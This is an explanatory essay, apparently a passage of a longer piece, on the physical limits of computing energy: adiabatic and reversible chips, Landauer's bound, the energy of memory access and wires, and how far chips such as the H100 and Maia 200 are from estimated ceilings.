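In the simulations, the simplest gate used up to 5.2 times less energy than its conventional equivalent at 100 MHz. A ramp at that frequency lasts 2.5 nanoseconds, for which the ideal formula with an RC of 1 picosecond would give a 1,250-fold saving. The saving reached 4.9-fold for a two-bit multiplier with eight gates, but only 2.1-fold for a circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers. In *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) also varied the shape of the ramp and obtained savings of up to 3.8-fold for single gates and 5.3-fold for an adder, compared with an estimate for conventional CMOS.

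Łukowski and colleagues' comparisons also assume that the conventional gate switches in every cycle. In practice, a conventional gate uses switching energy only when its output changes, whereas an adiabatic gate charges one of its two output wires in every cycle. If the conventional gate switched in 10% of cycles, the share that Ho and colleagues estimate for a typical chip, it would use about half as much energy as the adiabatic gate. Thornton therefore thinks adiabatic circuits are best suited to hardware that is always busy, such as the repetitive arithmetic in AI accelerators, with conventional circuits handling the control.

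Generating the ramps also takes energy. Łukowski and colleagues designed an oscillator to do this and found that the simplest gate used almost the same energy with it as with an ideal supply. That comparison excludes the oscillator's own consumption, which they report as 1,338 microwatts at 0.9 volts and 3 GHz. The oscillator could drive about 1,024 of the simplest gates without much distortion. At that load, it uses 4.4×10⁻¹⁶ joules per gate per cycle, over four times what such a gate uses at its most favourable setting. Including the supply would probably eliminate the saving at the gates. Łukowski and colleagues suggest replacing the oscillator's separate capacitor with the capacitance of the gates, which might reduce this overhead. Thornton leaves clock generation out of his energy figures.

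### Whether the savings survive

David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the idea that reversible computing avoids Landauer's bound. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he argued that a reversible computer must store enough information to undo its work. Reusing the computer requires erasing this information and the old input, which "wipes out any energy savings".

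The first part of this argument leaves out Bennett's backward run, which clears the stored history without irreversibly erasing it. The second part is correct if nobody keeps a copy of the input elsewhere, but the input is usually a small part of the total, as it was for the digit classifier.

Wolpert's conclusion does hold when a reversible machine is compared with a perfect device that turns each input directly into its output. If both end in the same state, the minimum heat they release is the same, because it depends only on the entropies of the input and output, so reversible computing saves nothing. But nobody knows how to build such a device for a large neural network, and real computers consist of many small gates that each discard information.

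Cannell raises more practical objections in the prize thread. He accepts that fully reversible computers are possible in theory, but says they need more space and time because they must avoid erasing intermediate results. They are also highly sensitive to noise, and they cannot correct errors immediately, so errors build up until the machine corrects them and uses the energy that erasure requires. An ordinary chip avoids this build-up by restoring its signals to full strength at every step, which generates heat.

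He is right about space and time. The minimum heat from errors depends on how often they happen. If noise corrupts one operation in 10¹⁵, a complete record of the errors contains about 5×10⁻¹⁴ bits per operation, so erasing it takes almost no energy. A machine that overwrote a random check bit after every operation would dissipate far more energy and lose most of the benefit of reversibility. Frank's calculation showed that recovering the signal energy need not raise the error rate. The gates that Łukowski and colleagues simulated also contain a latch that pulls each output to full voltage in every cycle, which stops small disturbances from growing along a chain of gates.

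Cannell also compares reversible computing to quantum computing, describing it as an exotic technology that needs temperatures near absolute zero. That description doesn't fit adiabatic CMOS, which uses ordinary transistors.

Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, agrees that reversibility has overheads. He told Open Philanthropy that some tasks, such as simulating a reversible physical system, need no substantial extra memory or operations. For others, designers have to find a "sweet spot" where the energy saved outweighs the extra work, and this spot will shift as reversible devices get better and cheaper.

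If each switch used 50 times less energy, the reversible classifier described earlier would use 12 times less energy than a conventional machine, even though it does about four times the original work. A program with a 16-fold overhead would use three times less. A program that saved memory through Bennett's deepest nesting would use more energy than a conventional machine, because it would take 58 times as many steps. If better devices raised the saving per switch to 5,000-fold, even that program would use 86 times less.

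Frank said that the transition to reversible computing could take decades even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems. He knew of no fundamental limit on the trade-off between speed and heat, but thought there might be one. He estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

### Chips built so far

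DeBenedictis (2026) reports in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to one complex enough to be commercially useful. DeBenedictis mainly blames the inductors, the coils that store the returned energy between cycles. Engineers rate inductors by a quality factor, Q, and a resonant circuit loses a fraction 2π/Q of its stored energy per cycle. At the Q of 20 that Łukowski and colleagues assume, the circuit loses 31%.

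Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, was made in an ordinary 22-nanometre CMOS process and contains both the reversible circuits and the resonator that supplies their ramps. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*) that her team had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic, which consists of shift registers and adders, "relatively simple and unoptimized". In May 2025, Kahn reported in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* that the company claimed a 50% energy saving in initial tests.

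The results from August 2025 were lower. Science News reports a saving of about 30% over a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist reports "energy-recovery factors" at 500 MHz of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for a logic circuit, and says simulations had predicted 2. These factors compare the power lost with a conventional driver to the power lost with the resonator, so they account for the on-chip supply. A factor of 1.41 means 29% less energy, which matches the Science News figure, and a factor of 2 would have meant 50% less.

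Quantum Zeitgeist misinterprets the figures it reports. It says the chip reclaims 1.77 times the energy that a conventional circuit would dissipate, which is impossible, and one of its headings gives the figure as "177 Fold". It also says that an adder achieved the 1.41 figure, while other accounts describe a shift register, which only passes bits along. If those accounts are right, the test showed energy recovery but not yet computation with reversible gates.

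DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. But a factor of 1.41 is only 0.15 orders of magnitude, while Davidson and colleagues estimate a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude between present chips and their ceiling. Vaire is aiming for 1 GHz in its next chip and plans a 2027 processor for running AI models.

Larger reversible chips need far more energy storage. DeBenedictis points out that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into the conventional one it replaces, and the saving comes from sending most of it back. A reversible version of a one-kilowatt AI processor would therefore need inductors to handle roughly a kilowatt in each direction. He proposes making them from superconducting films, which store energy in the motion of electrons instead of in a magnetic field and so take less space. By his calculation, one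 layer of film would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer and dissipates up to 165 milliwatts. Converting an AI processor such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

Superconducting devices can also store bits. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a memory bit that flips at an estimated five times the physical limit at −269 °C, and on a claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. If the limit is Landauer's bound at that temperature, a flip takes about 2×10⁻²² joules, or a fourteenth of the bound at room temperature. Amir notes, however, that refrigeration cancels much of the advantage. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the total would be five times the room-temperature bound, and real refrigerators need several times more energy than that. The estimate also covers only a single memory bit, not the circuits that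 would compute with it.

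## Memory access and wires in the energy account

AI chips often use more energy to fetch numbers than to calculate with them. A language model's weights are stored in memory chips next to the processor, and the hardware has to move them to the processor before it can use them. A ceiling based only on the erasures in the arithmetic leaves out this energy. It can still be a valid maximum, but it is a poor forecast of what chips will achieve.

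Some writers make the opposite mistake and treat the losses in present wires as a law of physics, which makes their ceilings too low.

### The minimum for moving a bit

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023) points out that the Earth carries all the data on it around the Sun for practically no energy. Landauer's bound applies only where the bit arrives. If the receiving cell holds a random value that can't be inferred from the rest of the machine, overwriting it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

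Landauer's bound for overwriting a 16-bit weight is 4.6×10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 K. Present chips overwrite the old value, but a machine could in principle avoid even this minimum, because the old value is usually a copy of a weight still in memory, and clearing a duplicate has no minimum energy.

### Fetching a weight for one user or for many

Ho and colleagues list typical energies for chips in 2023. Reading from DRAM, a computer's main memory, takes about 5 picojoules (pJ) per bit, and an FP16 operation takes about 0.15 pJ. Reading a 16-bit weight therefore takes 80 pJ, about as much as 530 FP16 operations and 1.7 billion times the Landauer minimum for overwriting 16 bits. They put the energy of storing a bit in DRAM at about 0.01 pJ, so nearly all of the 5 pJ goes into reaching the cell and carrying its contents to the processor.

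When a language model serves a single user, it uses each weight for one multiply-add per token. A multiply-add is two FLOP, so reading the weight takes 40 pJ per FLOP. A server can instead process requests in batches, reading each weight once for the whole batch. With 256 requests per batch, reading takes 0.16 pJ per FLOP, about as much as the arithmetic.

More recent measurements give higher figures for both. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use 11.68 pJ per bit and 0.52 pJ per FP16 FLOP for Nvidia's H100, which has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. The next table applies both sets of figures to 16-bit weights:

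| Requests sharing each read | Reading, 2023 figures (pJ per FLOP) | Reading and arithmetic, 2023 figures | Reading, H100 (pJ per FLOP) | Reading and arithmetic, H100 | FLOP per joule, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 93 | 94 | 1.1×10¹⁰ |
| 16 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 1.6×10¹¹ |
| 256 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.1×10¹² |
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 1.8×10¹² |

When a model that uses 100 billion weights per token serves one user, each token takes 19 joules for reading the weights from memory and 0.1 joules for arithmetic. A chip doing the same arithmetic gets about 100 times more FLOP per joule when 256 requests share each read than when it serves one request. A paper that compares "present chips" with a physical limit should therefore state how many requests share each read.

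Vartziotis and colleagues overestimate the arithmetic energy by a factor of about three because they assume 6 FLOP per weight for each token, the usual figure for training, whereas generating a token takes about 2. With one user, this hardly changes the total because most of the energy goes to reading from memory.

Measurements on real chips roughly agree with the table. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, found that an H100 uses about 1 pJ per FLOP when arithmetic keeps it fully busy, and 10 to 1,000 times more with small batches. *The 1/W Law* (2026) reports that an H100 draws 300 watts with one request and 600 watts with 128. If each step took the same time in both cases, the energy per token would fall 64-fold, close to the 75-fold drop that the table's method gives. The agreement is partly luck, because the 300 watts include power that the chip draws regardless of workload, and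 steps take longer with more requests.

### Why chips can't always share the reading

A provider can't keep enlarging the batch, because users would wait longer for each token. Adiletta and colleagues consider small batches necessary for models that generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A model also stores intermediate results for each conversation, and no other request can use them. If they take up one gigabyte, reading them takes 0.09 joules per token at the H100's rate. That nearly equals the energy of all the arithmetic in the 100-billion-weight example, and a larger batch doesn't reduce it.

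The limit on waiting time can, surprisingly, make faster arithmetic save more energy than faster memory. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for estimating the energy use of AI hardware and uses it to simulate 144 processors running a large language model that had to give each user at least 15 tokens per second. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic cut the energy per token by up to 31%, compared with 26% for doubling the speed of the memory. Faster arithmetic allowed larger batches within the time limit, so more requests shared each memory read.

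Small batches also waste arithmetic. The circuits that multiply matrices work on blocks of a fixed size, with empty places filled by zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100, the Nvidia AI processor that preceded the H100, performed up to 64 times as many operations as the model needed. This padding and the data movement it causes accounted for up to a fifth of the energy used by the chip's activity. Counting operations on padding as useful FLOP would make the chip look up to 64 times as efficient as it is.

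### Where the energy of a memory access goes

Karfakis and colleagues also list the energy of each kind of memory access on the A100, where an FP16 operation takes 0.70 pJ:

| Source of the weight | Energy per bit (pJ) | Energy per 16-bit weight (pJ) | Equivalent FP16 operations | Multiple of 16 kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small memory inside a processor core | 1.6 | 25 | 36 | 550 million |
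| Cache shared by all cores | 4.7 | 75 | 108 | 1.6 billion |
| Another processor, over a cable or circuit board | 8 | 128 | 183 | 2.8 billion |
| HBM | 13.1 | 210 | 300 | 4.6 billion |

Delivering one weight from even the nearest of these memories takes as much energy as 36 operations. A weight from HBM usually also passes through the shared cache and the core's own memory, for a total of about 310 pJ.

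The memory chips use only 4.6 of the 13.1 pJ for HBM. The processor uses the other 8.5 pJ, mostly outside its arithmetic circuits. The 5 pJ that Ho and colleagues give for DRAM therefore seems to leave out much of the data's path, which would explain why the newer figures are higher even though memory has improved. For HBM3e, a more recent type, Adiletta and colleagues cite 3.44 pJ per bit for the memory alone.

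Within the memory, most of the energy goes into moving data through wires. Adiletta and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which moving data inside the stack took 74% of the energy when a processor read long runs of data. In their own model, moving a bit through each millimetre of wire inside a memory chip takes 0.2 pJ. They propose stacks with much less capacity and therefore shorter wires, which they estimate would need only 1.45 pJ per bit but cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

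Lower voltages also reduce the energy used to move data. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, report that Samsung cut the operating voltage of its memory interface from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so this cut alone would save about half the energy for the same wires and signals. Shorter wires and lower voltages do not change Landauer's bound, and the memory's energy use is still billions of times higher than the bound.

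### Cannell's model of wires

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* derives the energy lost in wires from Landauer's bound. He divides a wire into tiles that pass a bit from one to the next. Each tile dissipates the minimum energy of a reliable bit, which he puts at 0.1 to 1 eV. He sets the length of a tile to an electron's de Broglie wavelength, the wavelength quantum mechanics assigns to a moving particle, which is about 1 nanometre for an electron with 1 eV of energy.

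One eV per nanometre is 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, which Cannell rounds to 10⁻¹⁹. A millimetre contains a million one-nanometre tiles, so sending a bit that far takes about 100 femtojoules (fJ), or 0.1 pJ. He calls this the "fundamental baseline" for irreversible wires and an "excellent fit" for measured ones. He estimates 10 fJ for wires at 0.1 volts with elaborate error correction. In the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he describes a piece of wire as a computer whose output is the same as its input, but further along.

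Cannell assumes 3 centimetres between a graphics processor and its memory. Over that distance, his model gives 3 pJ per bit, close to the 3.44 pJ for HBM3e. But ordinary circuit theory gives the same answer without Landauer's bound. According to Ho and colleagues, wires on chips have a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. Charging a millimetre of wire to 1 volt therefore loses CV²/2 = 100 fJ, and discharging it loses the same amount.

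The two calculations match at 1 volt because a wire with this capacitance then holds about 1.2 extra electrons per nanometre, and Cannell's model happens to assume one electron with 1 eV of energy per nanometre. They disagree at other voltages. Lowering the voltage to 0.1 volts reduces both the number of extra electrons and the energy of each, so the capacitance formula gives 1 fJ per millimetre, whereas Cannell's model gives 10 fJ.

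### The objections from Byrnes and spxtr

Byrnes argues that the tiles don't exist. Landauer's bound would apply to them only if each held its own bit and had to overwrite it. When the voltage on a 100-micrometre wire rises from zero over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises everywhere together. The parts of the wire never hold different values, so there are no separate bits to erase.

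He also argues that a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length fully describe its electrical behaviour. A metal with many electrons of low mobility can have the same resistance as a metal with fewer, more mobile ones, and wires made from the two will then lose the same energy. In Cannell's model, however, the loss depends on properties of single electrons that ordinary electrical measurements of the wire could not reveal.

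The commenter spxtr objected that signals don't travel by hopping from electron to electron. A voltage spreads through the electric and magnetic fields in and around the wire, while the electrons barely move. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the commenter's counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal with a bandwidth of 5 GHz. At the manufacturer's rated loss, about 0.08 watts reach the far end (spxtr mistakenly wrote 0.094, which hardly affects the result). By Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable can then carry about 160 billion bits per second. It therefore loses roughly 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, over 100 times less than Cannell's lower figure.

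No real receiver could reach this data rate, because it would have to distinguish about 56,000 voltage levels ten billion times a second. Cannell replied that actual cable equipment uses about 1 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre.

But a weaker signal makes the counterexample stronger. By the same formula, a signal of about one nanowatt could carry 10 billion bits per second at one bit per sample, given ideal error correction and a receiver that added no noise. Each bit would then take about 10⁻¹⁹ joules to travel the whole 100 metres, which is the energy Cannell's model assigns to a single nanometre.

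### Why chips still lose so much in their wires

Byrnes attributes the losses to a mismatch in voltage. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but he estimates that a 0.7-millivolt signal would stand out from the thermal noise in a wire. Chips run their wires at the transistor's voltage. Because the loss grows with the square of the voltage, the wires lose about 500,000 times more energy than they would at 0.7 millivolts.

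Byrnes describes two ways to remove the mismatch. A tiny converter in front of each transistor could raise the voltage of a weak signal, or a different kind of switch could respond to millivolts directly. One candidate for such a switch is a microscopic mechanical arm that carries hundreds of electron charges, so even a low voltage moves it with much more energy than thermal noise does. He thinks the physics is sound but doubts that commercial chips will use such devices soon.

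The full saving would apply only to long wires. Byrnes allows that reliable signalling might inevitably dissipate up to 20 kT per bit regardless of distance, and treats this as negligible. With the capacitance he assumes, a 1-millimetre wire at 500 millivolts loses about 2.7 million kT per bit, so a floor of 20 kT would still permit a 130,000-fold improvement. A 1-micrometre wire loses only about 2,700 kT, so the same floor would limit the improvement to 130-fold. Chips contain many short wires, so their total wire losses might fall by much less than six orders of magnitude even if his low-voltage switches worked.

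### Cannell's reply and the prize

In a comment below Byrnes's post, Cannell regretted using the word "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off between size, speed and energy for very small wires that dissipate their signals. He agreed that larger signals such as electromagnetic waves can use much less energy per bit, and estimated that carbon nanotubes might need only about 0.1 fJ per millimetre, though they would be slower. The coaxial cable doesn't contradict this narrower claim, because it is more than two centimetres thick.

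Cannell still saw evidence of a hard limit because nerve fibres and copper wires use similar amounts of energy per bit per unit distance, even though evolution and engineers arrived at them separately. Byrnes finds the similarity between Cannell's model and real chips much less surprising. Capacitance per unit length varies little between wires of similar shape, and ordinary transistors need similar voltages, so the energy lost per millimetre can't vary much either. His rough calculation from capacitance and voltage gives about 11 fJ per bit per millimetre, near the bottom of Cannell's range.

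Another commenter traced the tiles to work by Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov on processors packed as densely as possible, where each switch has to pass its output to about four others. Cavin and Zhirnov calculated how many electrons the connecting wire must hold for each receiver to have a good chance of detecting one. The result is roughly one switching energy per tile of wire. This figure applies to copying a bit to several nearby receivers, not to sending it over a distance. For long wires, Cavin and Zhirnov use the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

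Part of the argument took place in a contest. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had offered $250 for checking Cannell's technical claims, and Cannell added money to the prize. On 24 July 2023, Gietelink Oldenziel named four winners, who received $150 each: Byrnes, spxtr, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues. Erdil had suggested testing Cannell's claim by calculating the heat loss of a cable.

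Gietelink Oldenziel judged the entries as a layman, on whether they brought new and substantial technical arguments, so the result doesn't settle who was right. He added that he had become much more sceptical of Cannell's position and that the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he still considered many of the essay's points about hardware design sensible.

### Optical and superconducting links

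*Brain Efficiency* itself exempts optical fibres and superconducting wires from the wire model. Sending light through a fibre doesn't require charging a wire, and a superconducting wire carries a steady current without resistance. Both show that the energy needed to send a bit doesn't have to grow by a fixed amount with every nanometre.

Optical links and superconductors are hard to use inside a chip. Light with a photon energy of 1 eV has a wavelength of about 1.2 micrometres, roughly 1,000 times the size of Cannell's tile, while the transistors on an H100 are about 0.1 micrometres apart. Each optical link also needs devices to convert an electrical signal into light and back, and these use energy however short the link is. Superconductors need refrigeration, which uses much of the energy they save. Cannell concludes that neither will replace the short wires that make up most of a chip's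 wiring. Byrnes agrees, and in 2023 he knew of no plan for optical links that would use little enough energy to replace 90% of the total wire length on a chip.

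## How far today's chips are from the bound

In a 2020 forum thread, the original poster estimated that computers were about a thousand times above Landauer's bound, and a commenter estimated ten billion times. Both had the arithmetic roughly right, but the poster was comparing one erasure with the switching of one transistor, while the commenter was comparing it with a whole floating-point operation. The gap also depends on the operation's numerical precision and on how many erasures it needs.

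### One chip, five distances

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example because Ho and colleagues use it as their reference for present chips. At its rated maximum, it uses 700 watts and performs 1.4×10¹² FP16 operations per joule, which is 7.1×10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The table compares the chip with several possible minimums at 300 K:

| Energy use today | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation, 7.1×10⁻¹³ J | One bit erasure | 2.5×10⁸ |
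| One FP16 operation | 1,000 bit erasures | 2.5×10⁵ |
| Switching one logic gate, 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | One bit erasure | 3.5×10⁴ to 3.5×10⁷ |
| Switching one transistor, 4.8×10⁻¹⁷ J | One bit erasure | 1.7×10⁴ |
| One FP16 operation | An estimated minimum for conventional chips, 3.4×10⁻¹⁵ J | 207 |

The logic gate range is the one Ho and colleagues give for modern processors in general. The transistor figure is the H100's total power divided by the number of transistor switching events per second, which is about 1.5×10¹⁹ if 10% of its transistors switch in each clock cycle.

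The ratio for a FLOP is larger than the ratio for a switch because each FLOP takes many switches. If 10% of the H100's 148,000 transistors per FP16 operation switch, each operation takes 14,800 switches, and each switch uses 17,000 times Landauer's bound. Multiplying the two gives the ratio for a FLOP, 2.5×10⁸. Engineers can reduce this ratio by making each switch use less energy or by using fewer switches per operation. Quoting only the ratio for a switch leaves out the second kind of improvement.

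### An estimated ceiling for conventional chips

The 207-fold distance comes from the CMOS ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated. Their model adds the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V².

Here Q is the heat from switching one transistor and N is the number of switches per FLOP. They assume that each switch also charges one wire of length L, with capacitance c per metre, to the voltage V. For every quantity they chose a range of values that an optimized future chip might have:

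| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch (Q) | 3×10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per FLOP (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (c) | 2×10⁻¹¹ F/m | 2×10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The 30 switches come from the 4-bit multiplier described earlier. Its gates need 368 transistors, which the paper rounds down to 300 because designers can often save some by building the circuit as a whole. The paper then assumes that 10% of these switch. This is generous, because 10% is typical of practical devices as a whole, while a busy multiplier is among their most active parts. For example, an AND gate that receives new random bits every cycle changes its output in three cycles out of eight on average. The upper figure of 3,000 adds ten times as many transistors for control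 logic and assumes that nearly all of them switch.

Ho and colleagues estimated wire length from the H100's power consumption. If charging wires to 1 volt accounts for all its power, each transistor has about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates in the most advanced chips. They applied the same factor of five to future spacings. The industry's roadmap expects a gate spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037, and they take 2.5 nanometres, about five times the repeating distance of a silicon crystal, as the smallest possible.

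The favourable end of that range assumes a tenfold reduction in wire capacitance, which has stayed at about 2×10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre since at least 2007. The voltage could in theory fall to 0.036 volts, but a transistor at that voltage would pass only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect that the error correction this requires would cancel the gains. They leave out leakage because they expect it to be negligible with good transistors.

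They also leave out the long wires to main memory. This is reasonable for an upper limit, but it means a chip could reach the ceiling in its arithmetic and still fall far below it in use. By the measured figures in the previous section, an H100 serving a single user uses nearly 200 times as much energy reading weights as calculating with them.

The range they print for wires alone, 1.5×10¹³ to 1.3×10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, doesn't follow from the inputs. The most favourable values give

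2×10⁻¹¹ × 12.5×10⁻⁹ × 30 × 0.1² = 7.5×10⁻²⁰ joules per FLOP,

or 1.3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, ten times the printed maximum. The least favourable values give 2.4×10¹³ instead of 1.5×10¹³. Multiplying by V instead of V² reproduces both printed numbers, so the square probably went missing when someone calculated the range. In their discussion of leakage, Ho and colleagues themselves use 10¹⁹ for the most favourable case.

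The slip does not seem to have affected their main result. They repeatedly drew random values from every range, treating equal ratios as equally likely and allowing for unknown correlations between the quantities. The results have a geometric mean of 4.7×10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. With V instead of V², the middle values of the ranges (on a logarithmic scale) give 3.6×10¹⁵. Random variation around the middle values can only lower the geometric mean, so using V could not have produced the published figure. With V², the middle values give 9.3×10¹⁵, which is high enough to be consistent with it.

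The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. In a summary on Epoch's website, Ho and colleagues therefore estimate that there is room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement, with a 50% chance that progress stops before about 200-fold. Their 4.7×10¹⁵ is a central estimate of the ceiling, not a hard limit for conventional chips. If every quantity took its most favourable value, the model's ceiling would be 10¹⁸ FP4 operations per joule, about 200 times the central estimate.

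Ho and colleagues say their calculation is based partly on Landauer's principle, but kT ln 2 barely affects their result. At their estimated limit of 4.7×10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, each operation still uses 74,000 times the bound. Thermal noise sets the energy of a reliable switch, and capacitance and voltage set the energy lost in a wire, so both energies would be the same even if erasing a bit released no heat.

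The estimate also depends on what counts as CMOS. Ho and colleagues restrict the term to digital processors that represent data as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose almost all their signal energy as heat. They exclude adiabatic circuits, optical links, analogue devices, computing inside the memory, and engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes. A chip that used any of these could exceed the ceiling without contradicting the paper. Davidson and colleagues apply the estimate only to the current kind of chip, which is consistent with this definition.

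### The precision trap

The H100 performs 1.4×10¹² FP16 operations per joule, and Ho and colleagues' ceiling for FP16 is 207 times higher, at 2.9×10¹⁴. Their ceiling of 4.7×10¹⁵ is for FP4. They assume that an FP16 operation takes 4² = 16 times as much energy as an FP4 operation, because the number of gates in a simple multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Dividing the FP4 ceiling by the H100's FP16 figure gives an improvement of 3,400-fold, which under that assumption is 16 times too large.

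The mistake is easy to make from the paper's abstract, which gives the FP4 ceiling and describes it as roughly two hundred times more efficient than current processors without mentioning that this comparison uses FP16. A reader who divides 4.7×10¹⁵ by 200 to find the efficiency of current chips will get 2.3×10¹³ FLOP per joule, far above what an H100 achieves at FP16.

The factor of 16 is uncertain. It suits the gates of a multiplier, but sending a number along wires takes energy in proportion to its length in bits, so a 16-bit number takes only four times as much as a 4-bit number. If the whole operation's energy grew at that slower rate, the FP16 ceiling would be 1.2×10¹⁵ and the H100 would be 840 times below it.

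A newer chip suggests that the slower rate is closer to the truth for real hardware. In Microsoft's *Maia 200*, its announcement of an AI processor that went into use in 2026, the company gives more than 10 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, or more than 5 quadrillion FP8 operations, within 750 watts. The table uses the square rule to find the ceiling at each precision:

| Chip and precision | Operations per joule | Multiple of kT ln 2 per operation | CMOS ceiling (operations per joule) | Distance to that ceiling |
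|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4×10¹² | 2.5×10⁸ | 2.9×10¹⁴ | 207-fold |
| Maia 200, FP8 | 6.7×10¹² | 5.2×10⁷ | 1.2×10¹⁵ | 176-fold |
| Maia 200, FP4 | 1.3×10¹³ | 2.6×10⁷ | 4.7×10¹⁵ | 353-fold |

The Maia 200 is twice as far from its ceiling at FP4 as at FP8, because halving the precision doubles the chip's operations per joule but quadruples the ceiling under the square rule. Applying that rule to the chip itself would convert its 1.3×10¹³ FP4 operations per joule into 8×10¹¹ at FP16. That would make it less efficient than the older H100, which is implausible. Efficiency probably doubles rather than quadruples because multipliers account for only part of a chip's energy use, and the rest grows more slowly with precision.

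Lower precision has also made progress towards the bound look faster than it was. The Maia 200 at FP4 does nine times as many operations per joule as the H100 at FP16. But a factor of four comes from using shorter numbers, if each halving of precision doubles operations per joule, as it does on the Maia 200. Chip makers can't repeat this gain for long, because two more halvings would take them from 4 bits to one bit per number.

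### The forecast of an AI winter

The thousand-fold figure comes from *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* (2020), a post by the LessWrong user hippke. An AI winter is a period in which progress slows and interest fades. According to hippke, the most advanced transistors of 2020 used 1,175 times Landauer's bound per switch, or about 3.4×10⁻¹⁸ joules, and on the existing trend chips would reach the limit in about 20 years. The energy for a computation could then cost $1 instead of $1,000, but physics would rule out any large further improvement in conventional computers. AI would have to rely on better algorithms, and progress would slow if they did not arrive fast enough.

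The error is treating transistor switches as computations. The post's summary describes the three orders of magnitude as a distance in "calculations per kWh", but the factor of 1,175 applies only to transistors. Later in the post, hippke estimates the electricity for training GPT-3 by assuming that Nvidia's V100 processor performs 7 trillion FLOP per second on 300 watts. That is 2.3×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, so each FLOP uses 1.5×10¹⁰ times the bound. By the post's own figures, the V100 is seven orders of magnitude further from one erasure per FLOP than the post's headline implies.

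A commenter noticed the discrepancy by trying the calculation on a PlayStation 5. The console does about 10¹³ FLOP per second on 200 watts, and at Landauer's bound the same power would allow about 10²³ erasures per second. The commenter attributed three of the ten orders of magnitude between these figures to the transistors, one to other inefficiency and six to the conversion from FLOP to erasures. Another user replied that a million erasures for one FLOP seemed excessive.

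A million switches per FLOP is too high for a minimum. Multiplying the significant digits of two FP32 numbers takes about 3,300 gates in the simple layout described earlier, roughly 300 times fewer. A million makes more sense as a count of everything that switches in a processor, including caches and control circuits. In the post's caveats, hippke acknowledges that designers could reduce the number of switches per FLOP by accepting lower speed. But that invalidates the conclusion, because if a future chip needs a hundred times fewer switches for each computation, the $1,000 computation can cost one cent instead of $1 without any transistor using less than kT ln 2 per switch.

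For the transistors themselves, the post errs in the opposite direction, because conventional transistors can't get down to kT ln 2. Given the minimum switching energies Ho and colleagues assume, the transistors of 2020 had room to improve only 3- to 110-fold. The post does allow for losses in wires and elsewhere, which could bring the winter forward to 10 years. It also mentions that reversible computers would escape the limit, if anyone could make practical ones.

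The V100 figure has the same precision problem. Seven trillion FLOP per second is about Nvidia's rating for 64-bit arithmetic, but the chip's special circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic perform over 100 trillion. The estimate of 15 billion times the Landauer minimum for one bit erasure per FLOP therefore falls to about a billion times at 16-bit precision.

### The trend since the forecast

Efficiency would have to double about every two years to improve 1,175-fold in 20 years. Progress was already slower than that when the post appeared. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and 2.7 years since then. They also cite 2.7 years for graphics processors at FP32 over the 15 years before their paper. At that rate, a 1,175-fold improvement would take about 28 years.

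More recent chips fit the slower rate. From the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022, peak FP16 operations per joule rose about three- or fourfold, doubling every two and a half to three years. From the H100 to the Maia 200, operations per joule rose about 2.4-fold in roughly four years after adjusting for precision, doubling about every three years. The second comparison is rough because the chips come from different companies and the figures are maximums rather than measurements.

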